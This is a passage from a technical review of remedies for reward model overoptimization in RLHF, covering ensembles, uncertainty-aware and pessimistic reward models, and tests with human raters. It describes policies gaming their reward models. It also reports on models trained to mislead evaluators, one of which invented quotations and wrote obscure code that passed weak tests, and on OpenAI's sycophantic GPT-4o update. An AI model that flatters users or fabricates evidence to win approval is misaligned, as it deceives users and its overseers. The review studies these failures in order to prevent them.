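| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

With the weakest penalty, the score fell in every column. The pretrain ensemble with the mean lost about 0.5 from its peak, while the single model lost 1.8. The ensemble's peak was also higher, so it improved the best score as well as reducing the loss when the penalty was too weak. With XL reward models, the ensembles' scores were still rising as the penalty weight decreased to 0.01, the lowest tested, while the single model's had dipped slightly.

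On TL;DR, too, overoptimization depended on model size. Judged by T5-XXL, pretrain ensembles overoptimized at the base size but not at the large or XL size. At the XL size, with mean aggregation and the weakest KL penalty, the pretrain and finetune ensembles scored almost the same, 2.37 and 2.36. Eisenstein and colleagues claim that pretrain ensembles were consistently better, but they are comparing the whole trade-off between reward and KL divergence, not scores at a given penalty weight.

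Coste and colleagues found that penalizing disagreement helped more in PPO than in best-of-n sampling. The helpfulness results support this only for finetune ensembles, the kind Coste and colleagues used. At the weakest penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the finetune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. The pretrain ensemble's members come from different pretraining runs and disagree more, so a penalty of the same form may have been too strong for them.

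### A judge with different training data

Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 Large, which had not seen the preference data, as an automated judge. They showed it each pair of responses in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. Because this was expensive, they used it only for policies optimized against XL reward models.

In best-of-n sampling, the judge's ratings confirmed that single reward models were significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles beat finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but the two did not differ significantly on helpfulness. In PPO, policies trained with pretrain ensembles won at least as often as the alternatives and stayed closer to the starting policy.

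PPO also showed more overoptimization when evaluated by PaLM 2 than by T5-XXL, with win rates under PaLM 2 falling as the KL divergence grew. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate performance. The same concern applies to Fu and Xue's gold model, which was trained on the same human comparisons as their proxies.

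PaLM 2 is not a neutral judge either. In the helpfulness comparisons, it judged a policy from its own model family. A preference for that family's style should mostly cancel out, because both responses in each comparison came from versions of the same small PaLM 2 model. Biases that PaLM 2 shares with the reward models are harder to rule out. For example, if PaLM 2 and the reward models both overrate long answers, PaLM 2 would understate overoptimization, as T5-XXL did.

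### Errors that ensembles did not remove

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways in which the trained policies' writing differed greatly from both the starting policy's writing and the preference data. They found five, using large T5 reward models and pretrain ensembles that averaged their members' scores.

- On helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data it was about 8%.
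- On TL;DR, the ensemble's summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied more. The longest passage shared with the original post doubled too.
- On XSum/NLI, the summaries became much shorter.
- They also contained fewer numbers, so they made fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

The policy trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, while the one trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short. On XSum/NLI, ensembles gave only small gains and pretraining seeds made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same easy strategy of writing very little.

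The preference for lists arose even though preferred and rejected responses in the data contained lists equally often, so a simple count of features in the labels would not have revealed this bias. Annotators did, however, prefer slightly longer summaries, and PPO amplified that preference until the summaries were far longer than was typical of the data.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Near the boundary between good and bad responses, members tend to disagree when they are uncertain. Far from that boundary, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction and so give similar scores to a response that none of them can score reliably. In theory, no combination rule can remove this shared error, and separate pretraining runs evidently did not remove it either.

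The evidence is weaker for lists than for length. Only three of the five members led to policies that wrote lists half the time, and the team plotted these statistics only for the mean, which does not penalize disagreement. If the other two reward models didn't favour lists, the minimum might have limited the increase in lists. They may also have favoured lists without their policies learning to write them as often.

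### Cheaper ensembles with adapters

Training five models from scratch is out of reach for most developers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, looked for diversity at a lower cost with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a network's weight matrix W and learns a small correction,

W′ = W + A₁A₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are narrow matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has about 66,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Each ensemble member gets its own corrections and its own head, and they all share the frozen network.

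The team used AlpacaFarm's two main preference datasets, one labeled by noisy simulated annotators and the other by people. They first trained a shared network with three heads on the simulated labels, then trained the LoRA adapters and heads on the human labels. They compared this LoRA ensemble with a single reward model, three heads on a shared network, and three separate models. GPT-4 scored the resulting answers by comparing them with answers from a GPT-3 model.

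All the ensembles had higher win rates than the single reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the LoRA ensemble and the three separate models did best. In PPO, the three separate models didn't fit in memory, and the LoRA ensemble did best. Ahmed and colleagues had found that three heads on one backbone nearly matched a full ensemble's gold score, so sharing everything but the heads may hurt performance more when a judge other than the gold reward model evaluates the policy. But the LoRA ensemble finished its training on human labels, which could account for part of its lead.

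On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 and the three-headed model 4.20, with reported uncertainties of 0.12 and 0.10, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean made no significant difference in any of the comparisons.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues stopped at 200 samples, or 4.3 nats, and at 300 PPO steps, so it barely tested overoptimization. It provides evidence that ensembles make better reward models within the normal range of training, but not that they prevent a later decline.

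### A reward model that estimates its own uncertainty

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, ran PPO long enough for performance to peak and then fall. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on four public preference datasets, including AlpacaFarm's human labels. GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers against GPT-4o's. The ensembles had five members and combined their scores using the same rules as Coste and colleagues, with λ = 0.5 for UWO.

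| Reward | Step with the highest win rate | Highest win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1 |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 896 | 50.3 |
| Ensemble, UWO | 896 | 47.8 |
| Probabilistic model (PURM) | 960 | 54.7 |

The ensembles delayed the peak by 40% but barely changed its height. A developer who knew when to stop would have gained almost nothing from them, though they allowed more margin for error in choosing the stopping point. Coste and colleagues reported both higher final gold scores and less overoptimization, but only the reduction in overoptimization clearly appears here.

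PURM, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, gives each response a normal distribution of rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that an annotator prefers the first of two responses is the average of the logistic function over the difference between the two distributions:

p = E[σ_log(z)], where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂².

Here σ_log is the logistic function. A small variance improves the model's fit to the label when it ranks a pair correctly, and a larger variance reduces the loss when it ranks the pair wrongly, so the model can learn σ from ordinary comparisons.

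During PPO, the reward is μ minus ten times a measure of uncertainty, the average overlap between the response's reward distribution and those of other responses. For two distributions with the same σ, the overlap is

exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(8σ²)).

With this measure, the penalty encourages the policy to write responses that the reward model confidently overrates. If σ = 1 for every response and nearly all have μ = 0, an ordinary response overlaps almost completely with the others and loses about 10 points. A response with μ = 4 has an overlap of only 0.14 and loses about 1.4, so the penalty widens the gap between them from 4 points to 12.6.

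PURM still had the highest win rate, and Sun and colleagues found that subtracting a multiple of σ itself worked less well. But the result doesn't show that PURM succeeded by avoiding responses whose rewards were uncertain.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether ensemble disagreement signals unfamiliar text. They found about the same disagreement on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese as on ordinary chat. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation, although the underlying Llama model may have been trained well enough on these subjects and languages that its reward models' agreement was justified.

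### Training the reward model against its own favourites

A reward model can also become more cautious by learning to lower its scores for the responses it would select. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, call their version PET. They start with an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

[average r of the best-of-n choice under r] − [average r of a reference policy's responses] + β · loss(r),

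where loss(r) is the usual loss on the preference data. The first two terms push down the scores of whatever the reward model currently likes best. The loss term resists this where the comparisons support a high score.

In principle, PET can correct an error that every ensemble member shares, because fine-tuning can lower a strange kind of response's high score if no comparison supports it. A bias in the human labels would remain, because removing it would increase the loss.

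Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR preference data with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from Alibaba, compared the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives PPO win rates, with the KL divergence in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| PET | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

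Without a KL penalty, PET prevented the collapse that an ordinary reward model suffered. Its policy diverged by 114 nats and still produced good summaries, so a large divergence doesn't always mean poor quality. But PET's best result was almost the same as the ordinary reward model's with the standard KL penalty. When the judge compared the policies directly, PET won 50–58% of the time against the four baselines trained with PPO or by direct optimization on preferences.

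In best-of-n sampling, PET's advantage shrank from about 10 points at 16 samples to less than 3 at 128, mainly because results with the ordinary reward model kept improving. There was no decline for PET to prevent, so its gain must have come from better ranking. Xu and colleagues did not include an ensemble baseline.

In another test, on movie reviews, PET had a positive-sentiment score of 98.3% and the best baseline had 95.0%. The same language model labelled the preference data and scored the results, so this experiment was also gold-scored. PET's margin was larger on this task, the only one with a synthetic gold reward. That is a reason for caution about the size of gold-scored gains, though the tasks differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

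### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model's features

Two methods from 2024 avoid training several reward models. *InfoRM* (Miao and colleagues) trains the reward model with an information bottleneck, which discourages it from keeping details of a response that don't help predict the labels. AdvPO, from *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compares the features of a response in the reward model's last layer with those of the training data. AdvPO uses this comparison to define a range of plausible reward functions and trains the policy against a pessimistic one.

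Ono and colleagues compared AdvPO with their own method, SignCert-PO, in the experiments where UWO did poorly on summarization. The results show how later remedies compare, but they add no evidence from human labels because a gold model supplied both the labels and the scores.

SignCert-PO builds on Dr.GRPO, in which the sign of a response's advantage A, its reward minus the average for the same prompt, decides whether training makes the response more or less likely. A reward error therefore does the most harm when it reverses that sign. If h is the response's feature vector in the last layer and h̄ is the average vector for the same prompt, the smallest change to the reward model's head that can reverse the sign has size

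Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each response's advantage by a weight of 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a response is at distance 2 from the average. If its advantage is 0.5, Δ is 0.5/2 = 0.25 and the weight is 0.6. If its advantage is 0.1, Δ is 0.05 and the weight is −1, so training makes the response less likely even though its reward was above average. Ono and colleagues set ε as a quantile of Δ within each batch. In one set of runs they used the 40th percentile, which reverses the update for 40% of responses.

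The table shows the percentage of responses that the gold model rated above a human-written reference. BSPO is behavior-supported policy optimization, which Dai and colleagues had found to outperform their baselines.

| Task and policy | Single reward model | AdvPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 47.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 58.1 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
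| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 69.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, but its lead was large only where the single reward model did badly. BSPO did best in one setting and fell well behind the single reward model in two, so its earlier success did not carry over reliably to other models and tasks. Several results come from one seed.

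SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When the penalty weight was 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with SignCert-PO and without it. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO gave a higher win rate and gold reward than Dr.GRPO with the same penalty. Dr.GRPO's highest gold reward during training, at a KL divergence of about 100 nats, was below SignCert-PO's final gold reward, so stopping Dr.GRPO early would not have been enough to match SignCert-PO.

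### Do different families of reward models fail on the same inputs?

Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining seed but kept the architecture, the source of pretraining text and the preference labels the same. An ensemble of reward models from different developers would vary all three. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether such an ensemble would help.

RewardHackBench is a set of 1,203 response pairs, each with one sound response and one deliberately flawed one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, lawyers drafted or revised the sound responses, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to add a single flaw, and law students reviewed the pairs. The remaining pairs came from an existing benchmark. Its developers then used 967 of the pairs to test how often eight openly available reward models preferred the sound response.

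The averages ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but the models had very different weaknesses. The table shows five of the eight models on four of the benchmark's 13 subcategories. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Fake authority (A1) | Broken reasoning (B1) | Caveats removed (C3) | Off-topic answer (D1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3B | 43.6 | 67.1 | 21.4 | 85.8 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama), 3B | 85.5 | 78.6 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
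| RM-Mistral, 7B | 90.3 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 44.8 |
| FsfairX, 8B | 83.9 | 57.1 | 40.0 | 50.8 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 98.4 | 61.4 | 77.1 | 64.9 |

GRM missed 56% of the A1 pairs and InternLM2 missed only 1.6%, so at most 1.6% of the pairs were missed by both. On these pairs, a second model family would supply information that the first lacks. To average their scores, a developer would first have to put the two models on a common scale. Averaging would then help only if InternLM2 scored the sound response higher by a wide enough margin to outweigh GRM's error.

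Other failures must overlap. GRM preferred the answer without caveats in 79% of C3 pairs and FsfairX did so in 60%, so both failed on at least 39% of the pairs. On B1, none of the eight models exceeded 79% accuracy. Subcategory rates alone can't determine how often all eight failed on the same B1 pair, which could be anywhere from zero to 21% of the time.

A shared base model does not seem to be the main source of similar weaknesses. GRM and the Skywork model in the table both build on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, yet their scores differ by an average of 16.5 points across the 13 subcategories. RM-Mistral and FsfairX build on different base models but differ by only 5.4 points. Their developers overlap, so similar preference data or training methods may explain the similarity. A developer who wants reward models that make different errors may therefore need to vary the labels as well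 as the pretrained model. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two pairs of models and subcategories with 46 to 134 examples each.

RewardHackBench also doesn't test for length bias, the bias that Eisenstein and colleagues documented most clearly. The flawed professional answers are about as long as the sound ones (the average length ratio is 1.01), so those pairs can't show whether all these families overrate long answers. GPT-5-mini also wrote the flaws on instruction. Training a policy against a mixed ensemble would instead favor responses that all the ensemble's members overrate, and those might be quite different from the flaws GPT-5-mini wrote.

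The HARVE method itself edits a reward model to correct known weaknesses. For pairs on which the model preferred the flawed response, Liu and colleagues calculate the average difference between the two responses' last-layer features. They do this for each of the three or four weakest professional subcategories, then reduce the part of the reward model's head that responds to those directions:

w_new = w − αPw,

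where w is the head's weight vector and P projects it onto the directions. With α = 1, the head ignores them. The team chose values from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edited models penalized features that they had previously rewarded.

Editing the reward models raised accuracy on the targeted subcategories by an average of 21 points, about 14 more than the better fine-tuning baseline did. Unlike an ensemble, editing can correct an error that all reward models share, but only if someone has already found examples of it. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited models. Lamparth and colleagues' work on length penalties suggests that such a policy might exploit a different bias.

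## Tests with human raters and use in production training

Stiennon and colleagues measured overoptimization with human raters two years before Gao and colleagues introduced the gold model. They trained several summarization policies against one reward model and varied the KL penalty weight, so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Paid labellers then compared the policies' summaries with those Reddit users had written for the same posts.

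### A human-rated curve

The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, roughly three-quarters of the final dataset. Small changes in the penalty weight had a large effect on how far the policies moved from the starting model. Weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats away. One heavily optimized policy reached about 250 nats.

With light optimization, the labellers liked the summaries better than the starting model's. With heavier optimization, they preferred them far less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Stiennon and colleagues describe the summaries at 250 nats as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, although they still gave the rough gist of the post.

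The rise and fall is therefore not an artefact of using a gold model. It is harder to tell whether human ratings follow the same formula. If the peak of the reinforcement learning curve has height H and lies at distance d*, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted becomes

R(d) = H · x(1 − log x), where x = d/d*.

The gain falls to zero at x = e, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If human preference peaked at 19 nats, an assumption made here for illustration, the formula would predict no gain at 140 nats. At 250 nats, it would predict a policy about as far below the starting model as the peak was above it. The poor summaries at 250 nats are consistent with this prediction, but also with many other curves.

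At a given average proxy reward, the human labellers found best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, although the PPO policies had moved further from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with gold scores.

Gold-scored curves look smoother than human-rated ones partly because of how researchers calculate them. Aouad and colleagues estimate best-of-n results by averaging over every subset of n responses from a larger pool. If the pool's N responses are ranked from lowest to highest proxy reward, response i ranks highest in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C counts combinations, and its gold score gets that share of the weight. Every point on the curve therefore uses the same set of gold scores. With human comparisons, each policy needs its own judgements, so each point has its own sampling error.

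### Optimized summaries are harder to compare

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often their labellers agreed with one another, with a reward model and with the word-overlap metric ROUGE when comparing two summaries from the same policy. The figures are percentages.

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Two labellers | Labeller and 6.7B reward model | Labeller and ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
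| Supervised, 1.3B | 68.6 | 70.8 | 57.7 |
| Supervised, 6.7B | 70.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| Trained with human feedback, 6.7B | 60.4 | 62.3 | 49.9 |

Agreement between labellers fell from 70.8% to 60.4% after the model was trained with human feedback, probably because the summaries differed less in quality. If each labeller errs independently with probability ε, the number of labels needed to detect a preference is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², and (1 − 2ε)² equals twice the agreement rate, minus one. The drop in agreement halves (1 − 2ε)², so a test would need about twice as many labels. This estimate is rough because the lower agreement rate has an uncertainty of six points. Comparing a remedy with a well-tuned baseline would probably require more labels for the same reason.

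The ROUGE column matters for constrained RLHF because half of Moskovitz and colleagues' true score came from ROUGE-2 and two similar measures of overlap with a reference. On summaries from the trained policy, ROUGE agreed with people no more often than chance. Moskovitz and colleagues tested dialogue rather than summarization, but the poor agreement is another reason not to treat their experiment as evidence of what people would prefer.

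### How far human raters have tested the remedies

The main experiments on ensembles, weight averaging and constrained RLHF used reward models, automatic metrics or automated judges to score the trained policies, so they can't show whether people would notice the difference between policies trained with and without a remedy.

AlpacaFarm comes closest, since crowdworkers judged policies trained on human labels, but none of the methods it compared was one of these three remedies.

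A single human test of a remedy need not cost much. In PPO with noisy labels, uncertainty-weighted optimization beat a single reward model on gold score in about 63% of comparisons. If people chose the response with the higher gold score 70% of the time, they would prefer the ensemble's response in

0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.37 ≈ 55%

of comparisons. About 725 judgements would give an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a tie with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Tracing a whole curve takes far more.

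Another remedy is to collect fresh labels, and human raters did evaluate a policy trained after this was done. Stiennon and colleagues gathered about 17,600 further comparisons before training their final reward models. Roughly 12,000 of these included a summary from a policy trained with PPO against the earlier reward model, so the new labels covered the kind of text PPO training produces. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against the new reward model ended with a KL divergence of 18 nats from its starting point. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

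This result shows that the whole procedure worked, but not how much the fresh labels contributed, because the team also improved the training settings and cleaned the data between versions. Length also accounts for some of the policy's success. Adjusting for it lowers the preference for the trained policies by about five points.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Human ratings are not always a good measure of quality either. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely because labellers in an earlier project had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF can widen the gap between ratings and quality by teaching a policy to make wrong answers more convincing.

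Both tasks had answers that could be checked. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the second, a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

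The team trained the models with PPO against three rewards. Two were reward models for question answering, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

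Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training, and earned more for correct verdicts. In the table, the false positive rate is the percentage of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

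| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | False positive rate, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points, but their approval rate rose by only 6.0. If correctness stayed the same, wrong answers they accepted must have risen by about 11 points and correct answers they rejected by about 5. In the other two cases, the extra errors came almost entirely from accepting wrong outputs.

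The evaluators remained careful, using the full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question-answering cases and for nine of the ten programmers. The programming result is the least certain statistically, with a p-value of 0.049.

The trained policy's arguments were more consistent than the starting model's, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. In a programming example, its code passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's, but it was hard to read and passed every test the evaluator wrote. The error in the starting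 model's program was easy to find because the code was clearly organized.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained the models using the official answers and tests as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The misleading outputs therefore seem to result from the imperfect reward rather than from PPO itself.

A gold score is correct by definition, so an experiment that uses one can't show a model fooling its raters, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Wen and colleagues measure the training reward, the evaluators' verdicts and correctness separately.

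An ensemble or a weight-averaged reward model can bring reward scores closer to human evaluators' verdicts, but those verdicts can be wrong. Suppose evaluators accept a wrong answer with invented quotations 65% of the time and a right answer with a clumsy argument 50% of the time. A reward model that predicts their verdicts perfectly still ranks the wrong answer higher. A remedy that makes the reward model better at predicting verdicts could even help the policy find such answers.

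### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues attribute their results to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and dispute this. They argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the findings.

The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the policy received only the first 482 during PPO, so it could rarely have worked out the right answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument but none of the passage, so they could not distinguish invented quotations from real ones. A persuasive guess was therefore about the best the policy could do. In the critics' own run of the original code, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

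Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full passage available to both models, and accuracy rose along with the reward. They had also switched to a model that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but withheld the text again, accuracy was much lower but did not fall during training as it had with the original code, so the missing text does not fully explain the earlier decline.

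The original team replied that many training systems shorten long inputs, and that they hid the passage on purpose to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. That is a fair description of some human feedback, since most people can't read 5,000 tokens within a three-minute limit. But a rater with the passage can still look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model couldn't do.

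The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so its central measurement, that people accepted many more wrong answers from these particular policies, still stands. It remains uncertain how often normal training produces such policies. The critics doubt that similar problems explain most of the programming result, where about 30% of problem descriptions were too long for the input limit. But that experiment used two easy tests as its reward, so it provides little evidence about reward models trained on human preferences.

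### User feedback and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users had complained that it flattered them and agreed too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A longer account from OpenAI describes several changes in the update, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on whether users rated ChatGPT's replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a passage saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

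A weighted sum of rewards can start to favor flattery in this way. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-feedback reward gives them 0.2 and 0.9 (invented scores). If user feedback has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds about 0.36. Two changes that each raise w by 0.2 can therefore be harmless separately but together put the flattering reply ahead.

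OpenAI had tested the update with people before the release. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model. The company looked at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it, and the results were positive. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company went ahead because of the A/B tests. The expert testers had been told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions didn't specifically mention sycophancy. Willison (2025) notes that OpenAI calls such expert trials "vibe checks". They were supposed to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss.

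The A/B tests and the new reward relied on the same kind of feedback, so a policy that learned to please users in the short term would tend to do well on both. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem when an evaluator had the same training data as the reward models. The evaluators in the A/B tests were people, but adding more of them would not have helped, and the useful warning came from people who were assessing something different about the model.

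GPT-4o's users also differ from Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who were trying to judge correctness and sometimes got it wrong. A user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may sincerely like it. The error is to treat that reaction as a measure of what is good for the user in the longer term.

Averaging several reward models trained on the same thumbs-up data would probably preserve the preference for flattery, since all of them would learn it. A threshold on the user-feedback reward, as in constrained RLHF, might have limited the damage. But if the company had chosen the threshold with an A/B test, it would probably have set it too high.

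This is the company's own account, not a controlled experiment. The update changed several things at once, and the account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of the other changes. It also includes no curve of proxy reward against true quality.

### Adoption as evidence

The GPT-4o update also illustrates why a developer's decision to use a method is weak evidence that the method works. OpenAI adopted the thumbs-up reward after favourable tests, released a model trained with it, and withdrew the model within days.

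A released model's quality doesn't show whether a remedy for overoptimization worked, because it also depends on many other choices about data, rewards and training length. If the developer used weight-averaged reward models and the released model turned out well, the averaging might have contributed a lot or nothing. Finding out would require a second training run that differed only in the reward model, with people rating both policies.

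Adoption also depends on how much compute a remedy takes. A developer might use a weight-averaged reward model as a precaution, without strong evidence of a benefit, because it takes little compute to run, and reject an ensemble that works because it takes more. Suppose developers adopt a low-compute remedy 60% of the time when it works and 40% of the time when it does nothing. Learning that one developer has adopted it then raises the probability that it works from 50% to only 60%.

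In production, developers who stop PPO early or keep a strong KL penalty may also stay well short of the point where quality starts to fall. A remedy could then improve the ranking of ordinary responses, as ensembles do in best-of-n sampling, but its main purpose, preventing that decline, would go untested.
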